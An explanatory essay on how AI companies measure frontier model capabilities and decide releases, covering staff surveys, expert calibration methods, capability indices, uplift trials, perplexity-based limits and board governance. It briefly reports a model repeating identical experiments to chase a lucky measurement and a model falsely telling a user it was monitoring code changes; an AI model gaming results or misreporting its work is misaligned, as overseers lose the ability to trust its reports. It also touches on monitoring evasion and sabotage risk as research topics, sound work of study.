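In its next survey, in April 2026, Anthropic asked 18 people about Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that it made available only to selected partners. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it asked respondents to clarify their answers, as they had for Opus 4.6, but it published them without following up.

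Readers could at least see the original answers, although Anthropic discounted them because of the earlier follow-ups, which METR had criticised as selective. The company judged the results consistent with the model not being a drop-in replacement. In *Claude Mythos the System Card*, Mowshowitz called this the wrong question. The results could rule out a replacement only if they were inconsistent with the model being one, and he thought they were consistent with it.

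By then the survey question no longer matched the threshold. Under Anthropic's revised policy, a model crosses the threshold if models could substitute for the company's entire research staff at competitive cost, or if automation has dramatically sped up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. A reliable "no" in the survey would still rule out the first condition, because a model that can't replace a junior researcher can't replace the whole staff. A "yes" would not show that the model had crossed the threshold, and neither answer would show whether progress had sped up.

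The verdict on Mythos Preview rested chiefly on the judgement of the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. That judgement drew on conversations with employees and observation of their work. Anthropic called it informed but admitted that its basis was hard to explain to outsiders. To illustrate that basis, the company published examples of the model's failures. In one, a user twice asked the model to fact-check a tutorial and still found errors. In another, the model finished an optimisation task and then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeating identical code to try to get a lucky measurement.

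Anthropic ran no new survey for Opus 4.8 in May. The model's *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) relies on Opus 4.8 being weaker than Mythos Preview, and adds five examples of mistakes that staff had flagged across about 5,600 sessions. In one, the model repeatedly told a user that it was monitoring code changes when nothing was running. These examples give outsiders something concrete to judge, and they count against the idea that a model could take over a researcher's job unsupervised. But people picked them because they were failures, so they can't be used to estimate how often the model fails or to tell whether a junior researcher would have done better. In August, according to a news story on the trading platform Webull, Anthropic reported that AI had made its research significantly faster but, in its view, not twice as fast. It was less confident in that view than before because its most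 concrete tests were saturating.

### How well experts judge AI

People are calibrated if events they give a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. A survey with precise options and a large sample is still misleading if its respondents are badly calibrated. METR's doubts about Anthropic's staff came from its own randomised trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025).

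The trial involved 16 experienced programmers and 246 tasks from software projects they knew well. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. Even after doing the work, they believed AI had cut it by 20%, but they had taken 19% longer with AI.

The slowdown found in the first trial is out of date. In February 2026 METR reported on a larger follow-up with newer tools. Returning programmers were an estimated 18% faster with AI, and new recruits 4% faster, though both uncertainty ranges included no effect. The real gains were probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and AI may well have helped most with those tasks. METR decided to redesign the experiment. Even if the tools now save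 time, that does not show that people have become better at estimating how much.

Anthropic seems to have had a similar problem with Mythos Preview. In the first weeks of internal use, staff claimed several times that the model had independently produced a major research contribution. When the company checked, each contribution was real but smaller than staff had thought, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledged that it had checked only the positive claims, so it would not have noticed contributions that staff had overlooked or underrated.

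Both examples show people overestimating AI. If the staff in the Opus 4.6 survey had the same tendency, their low answers would be more reassuring than they look. But assuming this is risky, because experts can also badly underestimate AI.

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records. One question was when an AI model would match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory work. Most of the experts did not expect this before 2030. Tests a few months later indicated that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had already done so.

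The mistake affected their view of the danger. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI reached that level on the test. AI had already reached it, so by the experts' own reasoning the higher figure applied. They might have been right about how the ability would affect the risk, but their headline estimate was five times too low because they did not know what current models could do.

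The programmers overestimated how much AI was helping them with familiar work, while the biologists expected it to take longer than it did to pass a test in their field. To correct a survey, a company therefore needs evidence about how the experts it surveyed err on similar questions. It can't simply shift every answer by a fixed amount.

### Structured elicitation

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to collect expert opinion without letting the most senior or most confident person dominate. In a typical study:

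1. A facilitator writes a precise question and sends it to each expert separately.
2. The experts give estimates and reasons without learning who else said what.
3. The facilitator returns a summary of the estimates and the main arguments to the whole group.
4. Everyone may revise their answer, and the process repeats until the estimates change little.

A Delphi study would address several of METR's complaints. Experts who had misread the question could correct themselves whichever answer they had given, and nobody would have to defend a high estimate to a colleague from the team running the assessment. Sharing reasons would also help. In the Opus 4.6 survey, someone who thought that better tools could unlock the model's "raw power" could have put that argument to the eleven who said replacement was unlikely. But agreement at the end may only mean that people have moved towards the majority,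 so the first-round answers should appear alongside the final ones.

Delphi normally gives each expert equal weight. Roger Cooke, a risk analyst, developed a method that weights them by performance. Experts first answer test questions from their own field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each quantity, they give a low, a middle and a high value, chosen so that they think the truth has a 5% chance of being below the low value and a 5% chance of being above the high one. Over many questions, the truth should fall into the four resulting ranges 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

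The analyst compares these expected shares, p, with the shares observed, s. For N questions, the mismatch is

D = 2N × Σ s × ln(s / p)

with the sum taken over the four ranges. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large by chance, which the analyst reads from a standard statistical distribution (chi-squared with three degrees of freedom).

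For example, two experts might each answer ten questions. For the first, one true value falls below the low estimate, one above the high estimate and four in each of the two middle ranges. D is 0.9 and the calibration score is 0.83. The second expert's ranges are too narrow, so three true values fall below, three above and two in each middle range. D is 15 and the calibration score is 0.002. The analyst multiplies each score by a measure of how informative the expert's ranges are, so that experts don't gain by giving uselessly wide ones. This measure usually varies much less between experts than the calibration score does, so the second expert has almost no influence on the result, however senior, and may get a weight of zero if the analyst sets a minimum score.

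Colson and Cooke (2017) tested this weighting on 33 studies in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*. They set the weights using some of the test questions, then used those weights to predict the answers to the rest. Performance weights did better than equal weights in most of the studies. An expert can still do well or badly on ten questions by luck, and a good score is useful only if the test questions require the same kind of judgement as the real question.

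A developer could write suitable questions without much effort. It could choose a set of projects that junior researchers had recently completed and, before running the model on them, ask staff how many the model would finish, how long it would take and how many errors a reviewer would find. The results would be available within weeks. Comparing them with the predictions would show whether staff know what the model can do now. It would be weaker evidence of whether they can foresee the effect of three months' work on new tools, which is what Anthropic asked about Opus 4.6.

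### Who has access, and who employs them

Neither Delphi nor Cooke's weighting can add information that the whole group lacks. The experts in the biorisk study could have discussed their estimates for several more rounds without learning what o3 would score. Experts first need access to the model, enough time to use it and the latest test results. Greenblatt suggested making sure that surveyed staff had used a model for at least one to two weeks, and publishing the exact questions. METR similarly asked Anthropic to describe what access respondents had and for how long. The Risk Report notes that some of the use covered by the Opus 4.6 survey involved versions other than the final model.

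Employees have the best access, but they all work for a company with an interest in the answer. Anonymity protects individuals from pressure in a meeting but doesn't remove assumptions that everyone in the company holds. Including outsiders can help. Suppose eight of the 16 respondents come from outside, errors within each group have a correlation of 0.5, and errors between the groups have a correlation of only 0.1. The average then carries the information of about three independent answers, compared with about two if all 16 were employees. That is a larger improvement than adding 84 more employees would bring, as long as the outsiders know the model about as well as the staff do. Otherwise, the outsiders' errors may be larger.

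The staff forecasts are also hard to score. The three-month period in the Opus 4.6 survey ended in May 2026, but if the model had replaced no one by then, that could mean either that it was incapable or that nobody had built the necessary tools. In April, Anthropic judged that the stronger Mythos Preview was not close to replacing its researchers, which suggests that the low answers were right, but that judgement also came from inside the company. To check the forecasts against more than later staff opinion, Anthropic would have to build the best scaffold it could, give the model a junior researcher's actual work for several weeks, and have people assess the results without knowing who had done the work.

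## What trends, trials and usage data can still measure

A model can meet Anthropic's revised threshold for automated research if automation has doubled the pace of AI progress. Staff can estimate that pace from the scores of many models over several years, but not by trying out a single model. The scores must share a scale, and few benchmarks remain useful long enough to provide one.

### One scale from many benchmarks

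A capability index is a single ability score for each model, estimated statistically from many benchmarks. Epoch AI publishes the best-known one, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It relies on item response theory, a method from human testing that can compare people who sat different exams. In the simplest version, a model of ability θ succeeds at a task of difficulty d with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − d)))

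so its chance is one half when ability equals difficulty. Nobody observes θ or d directly. A program looks for the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once. Fuller versions, such as the one in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), also estimate how sharply each benchmark's scores rise with ability and how noisy they are.

Rearranging the formula gives θ − d = ln(p / (1 − p)), which is enough to place two models and two benchmarks by hand. The scores in this example are invented.

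| | Benchmark X | Benchmark Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 12% |
| Model B | not tested | 73% |

The scale has no natural zero, so we can set X's difficulty to 0. Model A scores 50% on X, so its ability is also 0. It scores 12% on Y, which puts its ability 2 units below Y's difficulty, so Y's difficulty is 2. Model B scores 73% on Y, which puts its ability 1 unit above Y's difficulty, at 3. B was not tested on X, but the formula predicts that it would score 95%. The comparison works only because A was tested on both benchmarks.

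*Frontier Lag* (2026) explains that Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on its own scale, then places every other model relative to those two.

An index can remain useful after any one benchmark saturates, but it still needs some benchmarks that the best models have not saturated. Suppose a third model has an ability of 5. It would score 95% on Y, where B scores 73%, but 99% on X, where B scores 95%. A few flawed questions could hide the smaller gap on X. If 2% of X's answer key is wrong, no model can score above 98% on it, and X alone could never place a model higher than 3.9. A perfect score would imply infinite ability, so *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* counts anything above 99.5% as 99.5%. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a similar index to study AI prices, starts from ten anchor benchmarks, each of which had to link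 older models to newer ones and still distinguish between the recent ones.

The choice of benchmarks also affects what the index measures. Anthropic's version, AECI, combines internal and public benchmarks, according to the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that the two indices diverge because Anthropic's contains more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics drives the upper end of Epoch's. Two models with the same score can therefore have quite different skills, and a company cannot tell from a score of 150 whether a model could help with a weapon. An index alone is poor evidence for ruling out a dangerous capability, and is better suited to measuring how fast models are improving.

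### Detecting a change of pace

To look for faster progress, an analyst plots the best score at each date and fits a line that may bend at a time T:

before T: score = a + b₁ × t

after T: score = a + b₁ × T + b₂ × (t − T)

The ratio b₂ / b₁ is the speed-up. If the best models gained 10 points a year before the bend and 19 points a year after it, the ratio is 1.9.

A trend line that is allowed to bend always fits past data at least as well as a straight one, so its good fit doesn't prove that the trend changed. Epoch AI guards against this by fitting several candidate curves and comparing how well each predicts data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures it examined showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI dates the change on its own index to April 2024, when the best score began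 rising 90% faster.

A trend line for a single company rests on very few models. In spring 2026, Anthropic fitted a line to eight of its models and found that scores rose by about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the line, about five months ahead of the trend. Claude Opus 4.7 came out later and scored only 1 point above the line. It had no effect on the estimated slope because it did not beat the best previous score.

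METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) applied the method to Anthropic's index with inside access to the company. Its main estimate, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), is that scores since October 2025 have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The earlier period began in March 2024, around the time of the acceleration that Epoch AI found, so this would be a second one.

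Other ways of analysing the same benchmarks gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports this range. The 95% interval is narrower because it covers only the uncertainty within one analysis, not the analyst's choice of method. A ratio of two slopes is sensitive to both. In the example with 10 and 19 points a year, if the newest model, one year after the bend, had scored 4 points lower, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to 1.5. If the earlier rate had also been 12 points a year instead of 10, the ratio would fall to about 1.3.

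When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4. Adding models can change the result because the index's estimate of each benchmark's difficulty depends on which models are in the data. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offered two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its recent growth look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the wider comparison misleading. To find out which explanation is right, a company would need tests that no developer has trained for.

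The estimates fall on both sides of the doubling in Anthropic's threshold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the August report in which Anthropic put the speed-up below two. The uncertainty is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so placing them on opposite sides of the threshold would be arbitrary.

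The slope also doesn't show what caused the change. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Taken at face value, that would attribute a speed-up of about 1.7 to AI:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.7

This figure is rough because the 80% is a judgement and METR called it substantially uncertain. The scores come from well-specified tasks, and METR was unsure how closely they track ability in real-world work. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, so the next estimate may be harder to make.

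### Trials with people

An index measures what models do by themselves. Uplift studies compare people working with and without a model, so they give more direct evidence of whether a novice could use one to cause harm. Researchers recruit people with a similar level of skill and assign them to the two groups at random, because people who choose to use AI may differ in skill or motivation from those who don't. Both groups can normally use the internet. Graders then score the work without knowing which group each person was in.

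Hong and colleagues (2026) ran one of the largest such trials in biology, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, in which 153 novices did laboratory tasks that together resembled the steps needed to produce a virus. Of those with language models, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The group with language models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

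The result is reassuring, but it is not a tight upper bound. Only about nine people finished the sequence in total. A rough 95% interval for the effect of AI runs from 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better, so the trial can't exclude the possibility that AI nearly doubled the novices' chance of success. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need about this many people:

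7.84 × (0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868) / 0.066² = 317

That is more than four times the size of the actual trial, with laboratory space and supervision for everyone.

Software trials are easier to run, but their results have become harder to interpret. In METR's follow-up developer trial, programmers held back some tasks, which biased the results, and METR (2026) believes that cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour also affected who took part. Time spent on each task is also harder to measure because some programmers now run several AI agents at once. If someone completes three tasks side by side in two hours, a researcher could count either two hours or 40 minutes per task, and the choice changes the measured effect threefold.

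These trials often finish too late to inform a release. Hong and colleagues ran theirs between June and August 2025 and published it in February 2026, the month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then announced Mythos Preview in April, Opus 4.8 in May and Opus 5 in July. A company could delay each release until a trial finished, but recruiting, training and grading can easily take longer than the gap between models. Smaller, quicker trials fit the schedule better but produce even wider intervals.

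Late trial results can still be useful if they show substantial uplift, because a stronger model will probably help at least as much. A trial that finds no uplift is little evidence about the next model, but it can show whether a benchmark overstates danger. If novices gain little from a model that answers most biology questions correctly, a high score on those questions is weak evidence of practical help, at least for similar novices.

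### Code, staff time and computing power

Companies also collect operational data, meaning records of how they use their own models. These records cover real work, accumulate continuously and exist before a model's public release. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

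Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, largely because Claude wrote much of it. The company said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. It also said it doesn't reward staff by lines written, which removes one obvious reason to inflate the count.

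Code output can grow much faster than progress. Suppose an engineer used to spend half her time writing code and half choosing what to build, checking results and talking to colleagues. If AI made the writing instantaneous and changed nothing else, she could finish at most twice as many projects. Eight times as much code would then mean at least four times as much code per project. Some of the extra code might make better experiments possible, and some might be padding or code that somebody will have to fix, but we can't tell which from the amount of code alone.

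Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate from the eightfold figure how much a researcher's total output had increased. Using standard economic models, he concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled that output (Kwa, 2026). He assumed that a line of code was as useful and as concise as before 2025, which Anthropic's own caveat puts in doubt. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

Even a real doubling of researchers' output may not double the pace of AI progress. Large experiments need computing power, so researchers who think of twice as many may have to wait for the same machines. Anthropic's proposed figures on computing power would therefore help interpret the code count. The slope of a capability index already reflects such delays, because the index measures finished models. Operational data can give an earlier warning, and the index can later show whether the extra work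 led to better models.

### How perplexity works

In November 2026, OpenAI put forward a measure that involves neither tasks nor staff. Perplexity is a score for how well a model predicts text. A company takes text that the model has not seen, splits it into tokens (words or parts of words), and records the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

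loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln(pᵢ)

perplexity = exp(loss)

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, its loss is 1.39 and its perplexity is 4. On average, its uncertainty was the same as in a choice between four equally likely tokens. A model that gave each token a probability of 0.5 would have a lower, and therefore better, perplexity of 2.

Developers measure this after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most of a model's intelligence comes from this stage and that other methods mainly harness it. He published OpenAI's figures with the argument. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity (another name for the loss) of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).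 A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

Perplexity avoids some of the problems with benchmarks, though contamination can still distort it. A better predictor keeps getting a better score until it nears the limit of how predictable the text is, so nobody has to write harder tasks each year. Perplexity also captures gains from better algorithms, which a limit on computing power would miss. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus made this point in comments that Zvi Mowshowitz collected in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

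Loss per token is hard to compare across companies because it depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Suppose two models give the same passage the same overall probability, with a total loss of 100, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 80. The first has a loss of 1.0 per token and the second 1.25, although they predict the passage equally well. Companies could correct for this by dividing by the number of characters instead, but they would also have to agree on the text. Mowshowitz suggests starting with changes within one family of models, though the tokenizer can change there too. He reports a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for such a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

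### The dispute over a perplexity limit

Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on perplexity, and not pass each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. He posted this days after Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with its AI. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, describes the post as at least partly a response to that news, written when METR's estimate had already alarmed many researchers.

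On 30 November, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman set out a wider plan in OpenAI's post *People must remain in control of the future*. Companies would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post calls perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ" and ties the first limit to whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman do not say where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

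Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed OpenAI's disclosure, published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool. He objected to using loss as a limit mainly because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards to solve problems and write code. The figures accompanying his argument, listed in oaoage's Japanese news summary *Anthropic の研究* (2026), clearly show this omission.

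| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but are 22 index points apart. A loss limit of 0.90 would have allowed o3 and blocked GPT-4.5, which scored 12 points lower than o3 on the index. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 also have nearly equal losses, but their index scores are 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz found little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later, so a limit set just beyond GPT-4 would have permitted most of OpenAI's progress in between.

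Kaplan also argues that companies could game the loss figure. Changing the training set-up or the evaluation format can shift the loss without a matching change in ability. A limit on loss alone would also encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which could be a more dangerous way to gain capability. He proposes combining several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. He offers to share data with OpenAI and others.

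His objections are strong reasons not to use perplexity as the only limit, and Pachocki had himself proposed using it alongside other measurements. But the alternatives are less precise. A capability index needs unsaturated tests, and estimates of the speed-up at Anthropic range from 1.1 to 2.9. Perplexity might work better as a trigger for further testing, much as Anthropic's 2025 policy used a fourfold rise in effective compute. A company would have to examine a new model fully if loss fell sharply, but could not use a steady loss as a reason to skip the examination.

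## How company leaders and boards decide under uncertainty

A handful of executives receive the test scores, staff judgements and trend estimates, and must decide whether to release the model, add safeguards or wait. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published an outline of who takes part in that decision.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembles the evidence | Internal specialists | Safety and preparedness staff | Staff who test the model |
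| Recommends | No separate body | Safety Advisory Group | No separate body |
| Decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership | An internal governance body |
| Oversees | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Board's Safety and Security Committee | Unclear |

### What the board sees

Anthropic's specialists draft a risk report, a periodic written argument about how much catastrophic risk the company's models pose. Colleagues check the draft for gaps and weak methods. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), they send the report and the internal comments to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only after approving the report. The 2025 policy required them to inform both bodies before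 releasing a model.

The board and the Trust must approve the report themselves if "marginal risk" plays a major role in the decision. Marginal risk is the argument that Anthropic's models add little to a danger that competitors' models already pose. A company in a close race could make this argument about almost any model, so it makes sense to require extra approval here. But the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, so they would normally judge whether the argument mattered enough to involve the board.

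The reports appear every three to six months, regardless of when Anthropic releases models. It released Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 between the February and August 2026 reports. Between reports, the Trust gets regular briefings, and the board gets quarterly updates on staff complaints that the company may have broken its policy.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends safeguards, and senior leadership can accept or reject its advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. When Delaware's attorney general allowed OpenAI to restructure in October 2025, the terms gave this committee the power to halt a release even if the company's own thresholds would permit it. Anthropic's policy gives its board no comparable veto over an ordinary release, though the board could dismiss a chief executive it disagreed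 with.

OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to satisfy Californian and European law. It commits the company to recording why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable, and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would fail. Directors could use the list of conditions to decide what to ask about after release. It is less clear who supplies the test evidence that an advisory group needs. Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI disputes.

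When a model reaches a threshold, Google DeepMind's staff write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. An internal governance body must find the case adequate before the model's general release. A model reaches the company's first cyber threshold if it gives attackers "sufficient uplift" to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", as listed in the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). The Forum warns that terms such as "significant" uplift leave developers to judge how much uplift is acceptable, which makes thresholds hard to compare between companies.

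Some of the most important decisions now come before release. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed Model 2, an internal model it had no plans to release. The company had reviewed the risks before staff began using the model widely, but this review was much shorter than one for a public release. It consisted mostly of discussions among senior people and drew on tests of earlier versions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report: August 2026*, welcomed the review but suggested that the main review should perhaps take place before wide internal use, since that may be more dangerous than release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues for requirements even earlier, during training. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

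### Treating "cannot rule out" as "yes"

When a test is inconclusive, a company can act as though the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. OpenAI has since made it a regular practice, treating models as over a threshold without direct evidence that they had reached it. It considers the performance testers get from a model to be a lower bound on the model's abilities. By December 2025, OpenAI was planning as though new models could pose a "high" cyber risk (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose ‘High’ Risk*). In February 2026, it applied the safeguards for High cyber capability to GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level.

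Six months later the same question arose about OpenAI's next threshold, Critical, which covers a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help. After a few days of internal tests on a model called Astra, the company announced on 7 August that it could not rule out that the model met this threshold. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it then paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including during training. On 1 September, with more evidence, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold.

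If OpenAI had waited for proof, it would have spent those 25 days working under weaker controls with a model that turned out to have crossed the threshold. But the new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs, according to Constantin, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run.

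Caution was comparatively easy for Anthropic with Opus 4 because the stronger safeguards were ready. The approach becomes harder to sustain as safeguards get more expensive, because executives have more to gain from deciding that they can rule out the ability. It also only postpones the measurement problem, since a company that treats all its new models as High still has to show that each is below Critical.

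### Replacing the threshold test with a written argument

A company can also make less depend on a yes-or-no answer about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. In 2025, Anthropic wrote a pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025), although the model was below the relevant threshold and the policy did not require a report. It later promised a report on possible sabotage by every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5. According to Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6, the aim was to avoid relying on "difficult and subjective assessments" of what a model could do.

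Version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, made such arguments central. In a risk report, the company considers a model's abilities, its conduct and the safeguards together, and must explain why the benefits justify the remaining risk. This suits uncertain evidence better than a single threshold, because a company can describe a risk as small but growing, and can strengthen one part of its case when another weakens.

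The new policy also changed what happens when a model crosses a threshold. Under the 2025 version, Anthropic had to put specified safeguards in place before release. Version 3 separates what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow the recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development. Its own plans include a public roadmap of safety goals, but GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that these goals are not "hard commitments".

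Anthropic still promises to delay a model over the automated-research threshold in two situations. If it has a clear lead over every competitor, it will delay for as long as it lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all competitors with such models have strong safeguards that it has yet to match. Neither promise applies if a rival is close behind and its safeguards are weak or unknown. Anthropic says it might pause anyway, but its leaders would have to decide that at the time. The old rule made extra protection the default when a test was inconclusive, whereas now executives decide whether their own company's argument is strong enough.

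### The August 2026 report

Anthropic's August report rated the risk from automated research "low", but Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as "less confident in this assessment" than before. Some of the new evidence came from CoBench, which measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score about 85%. Because diagnosing known problems is only part of research, reaching 85% would not prove that a model could do the job. Model 2's lower score is better evidence that it can't, provided that Anthropic's 85% estimate is about right.

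Anthropic had reworded the automated-research threshold five weeks before it published the report. In the July version, the ability to replace the whole research staff counts only if the models would cost no more than five times as much as the staff. A doubling of AI progress counts only if the new pace is twice both the pace Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest pace it sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Automation must also plausibly account for much of the increase, and the trend must point to further acceleration.

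Doubling the pace of progress is a demanding standard. If better algorithms and more computing power normally make training 9 times as effective each year, doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one, so training becomes 81 times (9 × 9) as effective.

The July revision also settled whether the threshold counts AI that only offsets a slowdown in research, which the earlier wording had left open. Suppose research has become harder and would have slowed to half its old pace, but AI tools keep it at the old pace. AI has then doubled progress compared with a world without it, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed. It reasons that such a trend might continue, and it wants the threshold to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. The new wording is easier to check because it compares progress with the old pace, whereas nobody can observe how fast research would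 have gone without AI. METR later judged that Anthropic may already have crossed this early-warning threshold.

The report also raised the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low", but it raised the rating because recent incidents had made the company less certain. Senior staff had argued both ways, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which attributes this detail to a review of the draft by one of Anthropic's own models. Mowshowitz doubts that the labels have strict definitions. If he is right, two directors could both accept "low" while one took it to mean a chance of 1 in 20 and the other 1 in 2,000.

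### When a safeguard is worth its cost

The difference between those two directors matters once somebody proposes spending money. A simple rule is to add a safeguard when

p × L × s > C

where p is the probability of the loss, L its size, s the share of it that the safeguard would prevent and C the safeguard's cost. Suppose a model could cause a loss of $10 billion, and a $50 million safeguard would prevent half of it. The safeguard is worth buying if

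p > $50 million / ($10 billion × 0.5) = 1%

This safeguard would save 49 times its cost at a probability of 49%, but only a tenth of its cost at 0.1%. Both probabilities fall under "below 50%", the lowest answer in Anthropic's survey on Opus 4.6.

The survey, however, asked whether a model had a certain ability, whereas p is the probability of the harm itself. If a model over the threshold had a 1 in 20 chance of causing the loss, and a model below it had none, the safeguard would pay for itself once the chance of being over the threshold exceeded 20%. That is an easier question for staff, but an answer of "below 50%" could still mean a chance above or below 20%.

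Disagreement among experts also affects the decision. If nine of ten experts put p at 0.1% and the tenth puts it at 20%, their average is about 2.1%, and a board that weights them equally should buy the safeguard. Telling the board only that most experts consider the risk negligible would be accurate but would point it to the wrong decision.

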